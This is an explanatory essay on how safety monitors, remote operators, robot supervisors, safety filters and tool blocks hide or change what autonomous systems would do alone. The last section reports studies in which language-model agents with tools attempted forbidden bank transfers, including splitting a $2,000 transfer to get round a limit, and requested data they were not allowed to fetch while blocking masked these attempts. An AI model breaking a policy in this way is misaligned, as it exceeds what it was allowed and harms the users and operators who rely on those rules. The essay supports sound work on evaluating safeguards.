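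That leaves a comparison of crash rates with and without monitors. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counts 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without in NHTSA's data up to September 2026. The newsletter gives no source for its figure of nearly 2 million driverless miles, but the figure fits Tesla's earlier statements. For the cars with monitors, usable mileage is available only up to mid-January, when Fortune (2026) estimated 800,000 miles and counted 14 crashes.

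| | With a monitor | Without a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 22 January to September 2026 |
| Reported crashes | 14 | 24 |
| Miles | about 800,000 | nearly 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles | about 17.5 | about 12 |

The cars crashed less often per mile after the monitors left, but there were so few crashes that this could be chance. The counts are compatible with anything from a fall of about two-thirds in the crash rate to a rise of about a third. Taken at face value, the drop would mean the monitors had negative coverage, as if their presence had caused crashes.

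Tesla also updated its software and moved into new cities, and as of July it had not yet used faster routes without someone in the car, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). The total number of crashes is a poor measure of the effect of removing monitors if about half are collisions that no monitor could have prevented. Counting only the times a Tesla drove into something by itself would be more sensitive, but would require the same breakdown for the 24 driverless crashes.

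The mileage figures are the least reliable part of the table. NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their cars drive or how many they operate, which two senators complained about in a letter released in June (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Outsiders therefore estimate mileage from Tesla's charts and remarks, and their estimates vary widely. For November 2025, Electrek used 250,000 miles in one article and read about 500,000 off a Tesla chart in another, while Fortune gave 700,000. If one of the lower figures is right, the cars with monitors crashed even more often than the table suggests.

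### What 380,000 clean miles can show

On Tesla's earnings call of 22 July 2026, Elluswamy said that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Dow countered that government files listed at least 17 incidents, but those 17 crashes happened with monitors aboard, so they don't contradict a claim about cars without them. Motorhead's tally is a better objection because it lists three driverless crashes a month from May to July, which means at least six had happened by the call.

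Tesla has not said what makes an incident notable. But suppose that it had a sensible definition and that the count really was zero. Statisticians have a shortcut for such cases, the rule of three. If an event happens at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n miles without an event, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than

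3 / n.

For 380,000 miles, the limit is one event per 127,000 miles. (The rule also works for the tracker's 170 rides. If they were a random sample, up to 1.8% of Austin rides could still have had a monitor.)

Human drivers in North America have a minor collision about every 229,000 miles and a major one about every 699,000, according to TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab*. If "notable" meant a major collision, Tesla's 380,000 miles without one are compatible with a rate up to 5.5 times the human rate. An average human driver would have had a 58% chance of matching that record. To show with 95% confidence that its cars had major collisions no more often than people do, Tesla would have needed about 2.1 million miles without one.

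If "notable" included minor collisions, the claim would be stronger, since an average driver would have had only a 19% chance of avoiding them all. But the limit would still be 1.8 times the human rate, and the six or more reported crashes make this reading hard to defend. One of them was probably the crash in Houston in May, when a remote operator drove a car into a tree stump at 2 mph. It is reasonable not to call that notable. But the rule of three only works if someone fixes the definition before looking at the events, because a company that decides afterwards which ones were notable can always get a count of zero.

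Some events may be missing from both Tesla's count and the regulator's. In August, a passenger in Austin filmed a driverless Tesla creeping back and forth in front of a row of plastic posts and then driving through them. The posts had been there since at least February 2024. Nobody was hurt, but hesitating in front of a fixed object and then driving through it is a problem that might matter more elsewhere. Near misses do not count as crashes.

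### One million miles and after

Tesla announced on 3 September that its robotaxis had driven more than one million miles unsupervised. If they had no major collisions in that distance, the upper limit on their major collision rate would be one per 333,000 miles, still about twice the human rate.

If the mileage figures are right, Tesla's driverless cars were crashing less often per mile by September, because their mileage had grown faster than their number of crashes. Motorhead counts nine driverless crashes in August and six in September, up from three per month before that, and presents the increase as a decline in safety. But the cars had at most nine crashes in their first 380,000 miles, a rate of up to 24 per million miles. Over the next 1.6 million miles or so, the rate was about 9 to 11 per million, depending on when the July crashes happened.

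Overall, the driverless cars had a reported crash about every 80,000 miles, nearly three times as often as human drivers have a minor collision. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because few people would report brushing against a chain at 5 mph. In January, Electrek estimated that the driverless cars of Waymo, which reports to the same regulator, had one crash every 98,600 miles.

At least one of Tesla's driverless crashes led to a hospital visit. It may have been a September case in Dallas, listed in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger reported seeking medical care.

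Tesla has since introduced the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so a monitor could not take over. It has been in service in Austin since 3 September. That day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Cybercabs had been in eight crashes by mid-November, according to Loynds's *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026). Four of the cars were driverless, and four were test versions with a steering wheel and a human supervisor. We can't tell from these counts whether the supervisors made the cars safer, because Tesla has not published the miles driven by either group.

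### Why the consumer record does not carry over

Tesla has far more data from its customers than from its taxis. Its consumer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes and accelerates, but the owner has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The company advertises that cars using it have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. In October 2026 it promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026).

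Even if the ninefold advantage is correct, it describes the software and the owner together. The rate for the software alone is the combined rate divided by 1 − c, as in the first formula. If owners prevent eight of every nine major collisions that the software would otherwise have (89%), the software alone is exactly as dangerous as an average human driver. If they prevent 95%, it is more than twice as dangerous.

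Nobody has published the share of major collisions that Tesla owners prevent. Waymo's replays suggest that its trained operators prevented five of the eight most serious contacts in 2019, or 63%. If Tesla owners did the same, the software alone would still have about a third as many major collisions as human drivers. But owners are untrained, and the software they supervise makes different mistakes. Waymo's operators also prevented more than 89% of contacts with crossing and turning vehicles.

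The ninefold figure is doubtful too. In their letter, Markey and Richard Blumenthal object that Tesla compared its airbag crashes with a broader federal category, crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, and compared its fairly new cars with the much older American fleet. Tesla also attributes a crash to the software only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If an owner sees trouble, takes over and crashes six seconds later, Tesla doesn't count the crash against the software, although the software may have caused the danger. Such crashes are especially informative about what would happen with nobody watching, because the owner, acting as the safeguard, tried to prevent them and failed.

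Owners also drive in different places from the taxis. Motorhead reports that 42% of the miles in Tesla's latest consumer figures were off the highway, whereas the driverless taxis have mostly kept to slower city streets. The taxis run a modified version of the software, too.

The consumer miles are still valuable for finding rare failures, and Tesla could replay the owners' takeovers as Waymo did with its operators'.

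### Remote operators as the new safeguard

A car without a monitor may still get help from remote staff, who can see through its cameras and assist over a mobile data link. The usual engineering standard for automated driving distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person advises the software, from remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates.

Tesla lets its remote staff drive its robotaxis when everything else has failed. The company called this the "final escalation maneuver" in a March 2026 letter to Senator Markey, quoted in Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*. According to TechSpot, operators can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can drive at up to 10 mph if the car's software grants them direct access. Waymo told the Senate that its remote staff only advise, apart from a tool for moving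 a stuck car at 2 mph, which it said it had never used outside training.

These limits make a remote operator a very different safeguard from a monitor. A monitor can react to a child running into the road, while a remote operator usually joins after the car has stopped and can't continue. That helps a stranded passenger but does nothing about a hazard the software has failed to notice.

Remote operators can also cause harm, which is the term f in the first formula. Motorhead counts five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since 22 January. If none of those three cars had a monitor aboard, remote driving accounts for an eighth of the driverless crashes. In the worst of the five, in July 2025, an operator drove over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and someone suffered a minor injury. Motorhead found no crashes with a remote operator driving in more than 2,700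 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company.

Crash reports include only collisions, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in Tesla's reports ended in one does not show whether remote driving is dangerous. That would also require knowing how many interventions went well, which Tesla has not disclosed. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

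Tesla also declined to give figures for latency, the delay on the link. Other companies reported average one-way delays from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and Markey's report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels about 4.5 feet at 10 mph and about 20 feet at 45 mph, which is a good reason for Tesla's speed limit.

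Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) that every robotaxi service depends on remote humans and will for years. Cars that rely on machine learning will keep meeting rare situations they can't handle, and someone has to deal with them. The car must first recognise that it needs help, and many robotaxi incidents happen because it doesn't. The remote person then needs time to respond. Ten seconds may be enough on an empty highway, but Koopman would allow 45 seconds or a minute in a confusing emergency, so remote staff can mostly help only after the car has brought itself to a safe state.

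The companies reply that their software drives safely without assistance and can reject bad advice. But in San Francisco, a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green, and the car entered the junction and had a mishap with a crossing vehicle. Koopman concludes that anyone whose input can cause a crash is a driver, whatever their job title.

Koopman has good reason to say that the service depends on remote staff, because without those staff, stuck cars would block streets until someone came to fetch them. It is less clear that the cars depend on remote staff to avoid collisions, and the time limits Koopman describes suggest that the staff mostly can't react fast enough to prevent a crash.

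No company has published a record of its cars driving without remote support. If the safety claim covers the taxi service as a whole, remote operators are part of the system, and the service's driverless record is the right one to use. But that record applies only while staffing stays comparable. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Tesla has not said how many cars each of its operators covers. If it adds cars faster than staff, or a power cut strands dozens of cars at once, remote help becomes slower even though the cars haven't changed.

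### The case for removing monitors gradually

Elluswamy's plan to start with a few cars made sense even for a developer confident in its technology. Supervised miles cannot settle how a car performs alone, so a developer has to drive some miles without a monitor to find out, and a small fleet limits the damage if the cars perform badly. If Tesla's cars had been causing major collisions at ten times the human rate, the first 380,000 miles would probably have included about five such collisions. Electrek unfairly took the plan as an admission that the technology wasn't ready, arguing that a company that had solved the problem would remove all the monitors at once. It does accept that going slowly was more responsible than what Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had been promising.

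Tesla's mileage soon grew rapidly. Its robotaxis took six months to drive the first 380,000 miles, six weeks for the next 620,000, and then, if Motorhead's total is right, less than a month for nearly a million more. When the rapid growth began, the clean record Tesla cited was still consistent with a major-collision rate five times that of human drivers. Formal methods for removing safeguards in stages would tie each increase in mileage to the evidence collected so far.

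For several months, Tesla carried passengers in Austin both in cars with safety monitors and in cars without them. If it had assigned the monitors at random, used the same software and routes for both groups, and published each group's crashes, miles and takeovers, outsiders could have estimated the monitors' coverage directly.

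## Robots tested under human supervision or behind a safety filter

Researchers who test robots in simulation can run the same scene twice, once with a supervisor and once without, which is better than assigning supervisors at random. *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method with a robot in simulated kitchens.

### The same scenes with and without a supervisor

The robot's policy, the program that chooses its actions, was a neural network made by Xiaomi that turned camera images and a written instruction into movements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can interpret images, supervised the robot in place of a human, using software called RoboHarness-Zero. By default, GPT-6 Astra checked the robot's cameras after every eight seconds of motion and did nothing if the robot was making progress. If the robot stalled or went for the wrong object, GPT-6 Astra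 reworded the instruction. If that didn't work, it could move the arm itself for a short time.

In one scene, the robot had to put a tool for peeling a cucumber on the cutting board. The supervisor told it to fetch the green-handled peeler, but it delivered a knife. The supervisor then guided the gripper to the peeler and handed back control, and the robot finished the task.

The supervisor was there to prevent failed tasks, not injuries, but the arithmetic is the same. Shen and colleagues ran 200 scenes both ways:

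| | Succeeded with supervisor | Failed with supervisor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded alone | 104 | 11 | 115 |
| Failed alone | 37 | 48 | 85 |
| Total | 141 | 59 | 200 |

The robot completed 57.5% of the scenes alone and 70.5% under supervision, which is 26 fewer failures. Because the researchers used the same scenes in both conditions, they could see that the supervisor rescued 37 of the robot's 85 failures, a coverage of 43.5%, while 11 scenes went from success to failure. With different scenes in each condition, they would have had only the totals, from which they would have put the coverage at 31% and might not have suspected that supervision could do any harm.

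The successes a supervisor spoils matter more when the robot is good. If a robot succeeded in 950 of 1,000 scenes, a supervisor with the same rescue rate would rescue about 22 of the 50 failures. Spoiling 22 of the 950 successes would cancel out this benefit. Shen and colleagues also tested a competing supervisor, which other researchers had prepared for a different policy, on 50 of the scenes. It rescued three of 20 failures but spoiled four of 30 successes, so the robot did slightly better alone.

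The supervisor intervened in all 11 lost scenes. In three of them, its corrective grasp missed and its software then kept the gripper closed, so the robot couldn't try again. In another, it apparently sent the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

Yet these interventions may not have caused all the losses, because the robot can behave differently each time it attempts a scene. As a control, the researchers ran the scenes again with no supervising model and repeated the original instruction every eight seconds. The robot completed 113 scenes, almost the same number as before, but it gained 17 that it had previously failed and lost 19 that it had previously completed. It also failed all 11 scenes that it had lost under supervision, so its original successes in those scenes may have been luck.

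The control also allows a better estimate of coverage. Of the 68 scenes that failed both alone and in the control, 22 (32%) succeeded with the supervisor. None of the 96 scenes that succeeded both times failed with the supervisor, although by the rule of three the true share could be as high as 3%. Comparing a single pair of runs therefore exaggerated both the help and the harm, because some of the differences attributed to the supervisor were due to chance.

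The share of failures rescued varied with the supervisor and the robot policy. A different supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol, rescued only 23 of the 85 failures. On a subset of 50 scenes, GPT-6 Astra rescued six of the Xiaomi policy's 20 failures, but only 18 of 141 failures by four other policies. The simulated kitchen paused while the supervisor was processing, which took up 87% of the running time, so the supervisor's help would come later on a real robot.

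### Comparing outcomes from the moment of an alarm

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer comparison, starting from moments when a supervisor might step in. The researchers saved the complete state of a simulated robot arm every eight or ten steps, then restored each state and let the robot either carry on or perform a fixed recovery routine of freezing, letting go of any object it was holding, pulling back and trying again. They ran 128,340 such continuations, most with a little random noise in the arm's movements, so each moment had a probability of success rather than a single outcome.

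This is counterfactual replay, like Waymo's, but it needs fewer assumptions because the original event also took place in the simulator. All 3,000 replays checked reproduced the recorded motion exactly. The researchers also didn't have to guess how other drivers would react, because there were none.

For one policy, they examined 66 failed episodes and looked for any saved moment from which the robot still had roughly a 50% or better chance of success. Such a moment existed in 14 episodes if the robot simply carried on, and in 33 if it used the recovery routine. But the routine did harm when they disturbed the same policy's movements more strongly in an easier set of tasks, reducing the number from 51 of 87 failures to 41.

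Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also tested monitors that stop the robot and restart the task when they detect a likely failure. One monitor flagged a failure when the robot's hand had hardly moved for a while. It caught 88% of failures, but it also stopped 7.25% of episodes that would have succeeded. The researchers calculated that if it stopped more than 1.01% of such episodes, the needless restarts would take more time than the monitor saved.

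That limit applies only when failures do little harm. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, so stopping the robot early saved only time. If failures broke equipment or injured people, a monitor could raise many more false alarms and still be worth using.

### Who supervises

Human supervisors disagree about when a robot needs help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. When they thought it was in trouble, they could send it to a new position. Everyone saw the same recording until they stepped in, so differences in the robot's behaviour can't explain why they stepped in at different times.

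Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot time to free itself. One experienced operator said afterwards that the robot would probably have corrected itself if they had been more patient.

The study allowed only one intervention per tunnel, so it could not measure intervention rates. But the timing implies that the rates would differ. If a robot often frees itself within 20 seconds, an operator who waits 10 seconds will record more interventions than one who waits 30.

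The quality of the help varied too. Jiang and colleagues continued the simulation from each intervention and measured how much of the tunnel the robot then explored. The robot covered more ground with help from intermediate or experienced operators than alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better without help. Only five participants were experienced, so the results for that group are less certain.

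Operators' confidence is a poor guide to which interventions were necessary. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced operators (6.8) and well above intermediate ones (4.2).

### Resets and repeated trials

A real robot can't restart from a saved state, so someone has to put the objects back after each trial. In *AutoEval* (2025), Zhou, Atreya and colleagues automated this for robot arms that open drawers, fold cloth and move a plastic eggplant. An image classifier labels each trial a success or failure, and a separate policy then resets the scene. The software keeps the arm inside a fixed workspace and restarts its motors if they fail. In a 24-hour run of about 850 trials, people had to step in only three times.

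This makes testing much cheaper, but it also changes what the success rate measures. When the arm was moving the eggplant into a sink, it often hit its surroundings so hard that a motor failed. AutoEval repeats such trials and reports only those without a motor failure. That is reasonable for comparing how well policies handle an eggplant, especially as the arms cost less than $3,500 and a sturdier one might have withstood the collisions. But someone who wants to use the robot would count a trial as a failure if the arm disabled itself.

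Suppose a policy succeeds in 40 of 50 reported trials, and another 15 trials end in motor failure. The reported success rate is 80%, but only about 62% of all the trials succeeded. Users can make this correction because Zhou and colleagues give them the number of motor restarts and human interventions with each result, but readers can't make it from a paper that quotes only the success rate.

The classifier can also be wrong. A close review of 50 trials found that it had counted three failures as successes, which raised the success rate by six percentage points. After about eight hours of continuous work, overheating motors made the scores drift. AutoEval now pauses for 20 minutes every six hours, but a robot working a long shift might not get those breaks.

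AutoEval's scores agree closely with those of human testers, with an average correlation of 0.94. But human testers, like AutoEval, put the eggplant back after every trial, so the agreement doesn't show how the robot would do in a kitchen where it had to continue from whatever state it had left things in.

### What a robot paper needs to report

Some papers report human interventions alongside their results. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which the team's robots searched tunnels and caves for objects. During the 60-minute final run, the human supervisor intervened five times, and the robots otherwise worked by themselves. The number is useful, but readers can't tell from it whether the robots would have found one fewer object without help or spent most of the hour stuck.

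For a success rate to apply without a supervisor, a paper needs to include:

- every trial that the researchers started, with the reasons for repeating or discarding any of them
- each intervention, who made it and what instructions they had about when to step in
- how the researchers scored trials with an intervention
- results from the same scenes without the supervisor, or an estimate from replay
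- any resets, boundaries and rest periods that the robot won't have in use.

When unsupervised runs are too dangerous, testers can simply count every trial with an intervention as a failure. In Shen and colleagues' kitchens, the supervisor intervened in 96 of the 200 scenes, and the robot succeeded in 102 of the other 104. This gives a success rate of 51%, which is much closer than the supervised rate of 70.5% to the 57.5% that the robot achieved alone.

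The fallback estimate, which counts every intervention as a failure, was slightly low because the robot succeeded in 23 of the 96 intervention scenes when it ran alone. The estimate could be far too low if the supervisor intervened more often than necessary. Counting all 96 scenes as successes gives an upper limit of 99%, so the range is wide unless someone works out which interventions were needed.

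Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, warn against treating task success as direct evidence of safety, because a robot can do something dangerous while completing a task. Developers often rely on software to prevent this, because it can check every command faster than a person could.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter, or shield, is software that checks each command before it reaches the motors and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates an early version with the example of a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the inflow valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

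The designers give a program these rules and a rough description of the tank, including its maximum inflow of two litres per second. The program works backwards from the forbidden states to find every situation in which it might already be too late to avoid them. For example, the shield stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because another six could flow in before the valve may close again. Within such limits, the controller can learn to save energy.

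Many newer filters for robots use a control barrier function, a number that is positive while the robot is safe and falls to zero at the edge of danger. The distance to a wall is a simple example. If m is this margin, one common rule, which Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use in *CBF-RL*, is

m(next step) ≥ ρ · m(now),

where ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.9, a robot one metre from a wall may move at most 10 cm closer in the next step, then 9 cm, and so on, so it never reaches the wall. If the policy asks for more, the filter chooses the permitted command that is closest to the request.

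### Why a policy may never learn to avoid danger

Many robots learn by reinforcement, in which the policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. Training behind a safety filter protects the robot but can leave a gap in what the policy learns. Suppose a drone is learning to fly a course that passes close to a wall.

1. The policy commands the drone to fly straight at the wall.
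2. The filter replaces the command with one that turns the drone along the wall.
3. The drone stays on course and earns a good reward.
4. The learning algorithm credits this reward to the policy's own command, which was to fly at the wall.

The drone never crashes, so training does not correct that command. Alshiekh and colleagues write that the agent "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions". If someone then removes the filter, the drone flies into the wall.

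Some shields instead give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. This prevents the policy from taking unsafe actions, but also from learning what those actions would have done.

Training behind a safety filter is a bigger problem than testing with a safety driver. A driver who takes over hides a mistake that the software would have made anyway, but a filter can cause the mistake by preventing the crashes that the policy would have learned from. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a standard algorithm without a filter broke the safety rules often at first and less often as it learned. With a strict filter, there were no violations during training. On a real robot each violation might be a crash, which is a good reason to use a filter even if the policy learns less about avoiding crashes itself.

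Developers can narrow the gap by penalising corrections. One method subtracts

α · ‖proposed command − executed command‖²

from the reward at each step, where α sets the strength of the penalty. The drone now earns less if the filter has to turn it than if the policy commands the turn itself. A policy that learned perfectly would never need correcting.

In practice, training doesn't produce perfect policies. If α is small, the gain from cutting a corner can outweigh the penalty, and a policy is poorly trained for situations that rarely come up in training. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore advised keeping the shield on after training, with or without a penalty.

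### Switching the filter off

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured the penalty's effect. Their simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds while staying within limits on its position, speed and tilt. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break the position limits. The score measures only how closely the drone follows the path, and the maximum is 250.

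| Training | Score with filter on | Score with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

In the final tests, no policy broke a limit with the filter on, but every policy did with it off. Stronger penalties led to fewer of these violations. The policy with the best filtered score (α = 1) lost 85% of that score without the filter. A developer who looked only at results with the filter on would have chosen this policy, which was one of the two that depended on the filter most.

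The policy with α = 10 could mislead a developer in a different way. It still broke the limits when the filter was off, but its average score was the same with and without the filter, which might suggest that it no longer needed one. To tell whether a filter is safe to remove, developers need to count violations without it as well as compare scores.

In the same experiment, policies trained without a filter or penalty violated a limit in 83% of training steps, compared with 0.2% for those trained behind the filter. These rates do not show which policies are safer when run without a filter.

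Yang and colleagues wanted to train policies that would not need a safety filter later. They used a filter during training and also rewarded the policy for staying safe by itself. Policies trained with only the filter became markedly worse when it was removed. A humanoid robot trained with both the filter and the reward climbed real stairs and avoided obstacles with no filter running.

A later test suggests that such results may not carry over to other tasks. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tested 75 policies for groups of robots, each in 100 episodes without a filter. One group of 21 policies had 724 collisions, about one for every three episodes. Policies trained with Yang and colleagues' method or with the widely used algorithm SAC caused 503 of them. Policies trained with the paper's own method, which also aims to make the filter unnecessary, caused the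 other 221.

Tests with a safety filter on can provide very little information about the policy behind it, even if the policy never trained with the filter. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes tests of a deliberately undertrained driving policy in four simulated traffic scenarios. Without a filter, the vehicle hit the edge of the road 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times on average. With the filter, it had no collisions in any scenario. The filter worked well, but the filtered results don't show that the policy alone averaged about four times as many collisions in the worst scenario as in the best.

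### Leaving the filter on

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude from their results that the filter should stay in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) goes further and treats a policy's adaptation to the filter as an advantage, because the policy learns to work with the filter and avoid plans that it would interrupt. If the filter stays in place, it is part of the system, and testing with it on is correct.

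For most robots, keeping the safety filter on after deployment is the better choice, but it isn't always practical. Yang and colleagues wanted to do without a filter because many filters must solve an optimisation problem at every step. Humanoid robots have little computing power to spare and only a noisy estimate of their own position. A filter that stays on must also meet several conditions.

The safety filter used at deployment should be the same one the policy was trained with. A filter added later may push the robot into positions from which the policy can't continue. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), a robot working near a person completed its task in 43% of trials with a barrier-function filter that pushed it off its path, and in 80% with a filter that only slowed it down along the path.

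The filter must also always have a safe command to choose. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) compares several filters on simulated vehicles that had learned to drive unsafely. Only filters that kept a backup manoeuvre available prevented every collision. The others had to relax their rules in 18% to 59% of steps, and each of their collisions came after a step in which no command satisfied all the rules.

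The filter's model of the robot also has to be accurate. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports an experiment in which the part of a vehicle's filter that accounted for tyre grip was removed. The filter still found a solution at every step and kept intervening, but it could now command sideways accelerations that the tyres couldn't deliver, and the vehicle left the region the filter was supposed to keep it in. A log of interventions would have made the filter appear to be working.

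A shield also depends on an accurate description of the surroundings. If the valve in the water tank let in three litres per second instead of two, the shield would still allow the valve to open when the tank held 93 litres, and the tank could overflow. A filter also doesn't prevent harms that its designers left out of the rules. For example, a filter that keeps a kitchen robot from hitting the walls won't stop it from leaving a knife within a child's reach.

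Testing the policy in simulation without the filter is worthwhile even if the filter is meant to stay on permanently, because filters can fail. Suppose the filter is not working for one hour in every thousand. A policy that would crash once every 100 hours without the filter then crashes about once every 100,000 hours of use, while one that would crash every hour does so about once every 1,000. Both could easily pass a 100-hour test with the filter working.

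Developers can also track how often the filter corrects the policy's actions. A rise after a software update may mean that the policy now relies more on the filter. But the raw count can exaggerate the danger. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe "chattering", in which a policy repeatedly chooses actions that would cross a limit and the filter repeatedly stops it, so a single approach to a wall can produce dozens of corrections. It makes sense to count each approach once, as with the payment agents that repeated a refused request.

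## Language-model agents tested with and without tools and blocks

The harness around a language model can block forbidden actions, as a robot's safety filter does, but it also provides the tools the model uses to act. Researchers can therefore remove the tools as well as the blocks and see what changes.

### How a model becomes an agent

A language model only reads and writes text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop:

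1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, such as one for making bank transfers.
2. The model writes either a final answer or a request to use a tool, in a fixed format that software can read.
3. The harness checks the request against any rules, runs the tool and adds the result to the text.
4. The harness sends the longer text back to the model, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer.

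Safeguards usually act in the third step, where the harness can refuse a request or ask a person to approve it. In its documentation, Cloudflare, which hosts agents for other companies, lists such approvals among the usual functions of a harness, along with writing prompts and calling the model.

Developers often test a model without tools by asking it to do something forbidden and checking whether it refuses. The model can't carry out the action whatever it answers, so the lack of tools acts as a safeguard that blocks every harmful action. The test can reveal harmful advice, but testers have to infer from the model's words how it would act with tools.

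### A simulated bank with a $1,000 limit

Yu and colleagues checked that inference in a simulated bank. Its policy allowed at most $1,000 per transfer and also forbade splitting a larger sum into several transfers to get around the limit. The researchers sent requests to two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, under three conditions:

- no tools, so the models could only reply in text
- a transfer tool, with the bank blocking forbidden transfers
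- the same tool, with the bank recording forbidden transfers but letting them through.

The requests were of five kinds, and none was an attack. Some were plain, while others called the transfer an internal adjustment, required some arithmetic, claimed an administrator's authority or described an emergency. Two models each received 50 requests of each kind under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,500 runs.

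A violation meant advice that broke the policy when the model had no tools, and an attempted or completed forbidden transfer when it did.

| Kind of request | Llama, no tools | Llama, with tools | Mistral, no tools | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
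| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Llama's average violation rate rose from zero without tools to 57% with them, and Mistral's rose from about 8% to 35%. Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that both models complied perfectly without tools, but Mistral's 8% rate contradicts this. Mistral's violation rate for emergencies was the same with and without tools.

The percentages probably don't apply to current agents, because Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and Mistral 7B, which was small even then, came out in 2023. Yu and colleagues also designed the requests as stress tests and expect lower rates in routine use. But the experiment shows that a model can refuse every forbidden request in conversation and still break the same rule most of the time when it has a tool.

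### The gap between 82% and 41%

Yu and colleagues report that, on requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs but completed one in 41%. They conclude that enforcement stopped about half of the violations the model attempted.

These figures don't support that conclusion. The attempt rate comes from the runs in which the bank blocked forbidden transfers, but the effect rate comes from the runs in which it let them through, so blocking can't explain why the effect rate was so low.

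Taken literally, the two rates would mean that Llama broke the rule half as often when nothing stopped it. The paper's worked example also suggests that the agent behaved differently in the two conditions. When asked to move $2,000, it requested a single transfer from the bank that blocked violations, but two transfers of $1,000 from the bank that allowed them. Yu and colleagues write that the agent saw the same information in both conditions, and they turned off the random variation in the models' output. If so, its first request should have been the same in both. Either the conditions differed in some other way or some randomness remained.

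The gap may have a simpler explanation. With 50 runs per condition, 41% would be 20.5 runs, which is impossible, so the 41% is probably 41 of the 100 runs with tools. The table's violation rate for these requests is 82%, or 82 of the same 100 runs. If 41 violations took effect and the bank blocked the other 41, Llama broke the rule in 41 of 50 runs (82%) in each condition.

Yu and colleagues don't give separate counts, so this is only a guess. If it is right, the effect rate is half the attempt rate only because blocking was on in half the runs. The block would also have hidden far more than the researchers thought, since an 82% violation rate would have appeared as zero.

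### A cleaner comparison

To measure what blocking hides, researchers need to count both attempts and effects in every condition. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) did this for six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, running every scenario without monitoring, with silent logging and with blocking. The models worked with invented records in fields such as medicine, education and law, and in most runs a user asked for data the models were not supposed to fetch.

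With neutral instructions, blocking changed the share of runs with a forbidden attempt by at most 4.5 percentage points for any model. Changes this small could be chance, though the test was too small to reliably detect changes below about 10 points. Leaks, in which the model made a forbidden request and personal data then appeared in its answer, fell by 6 to 31 points. Counting only leaks would have made the models look safer, even though they made forbidden attempts about as often.

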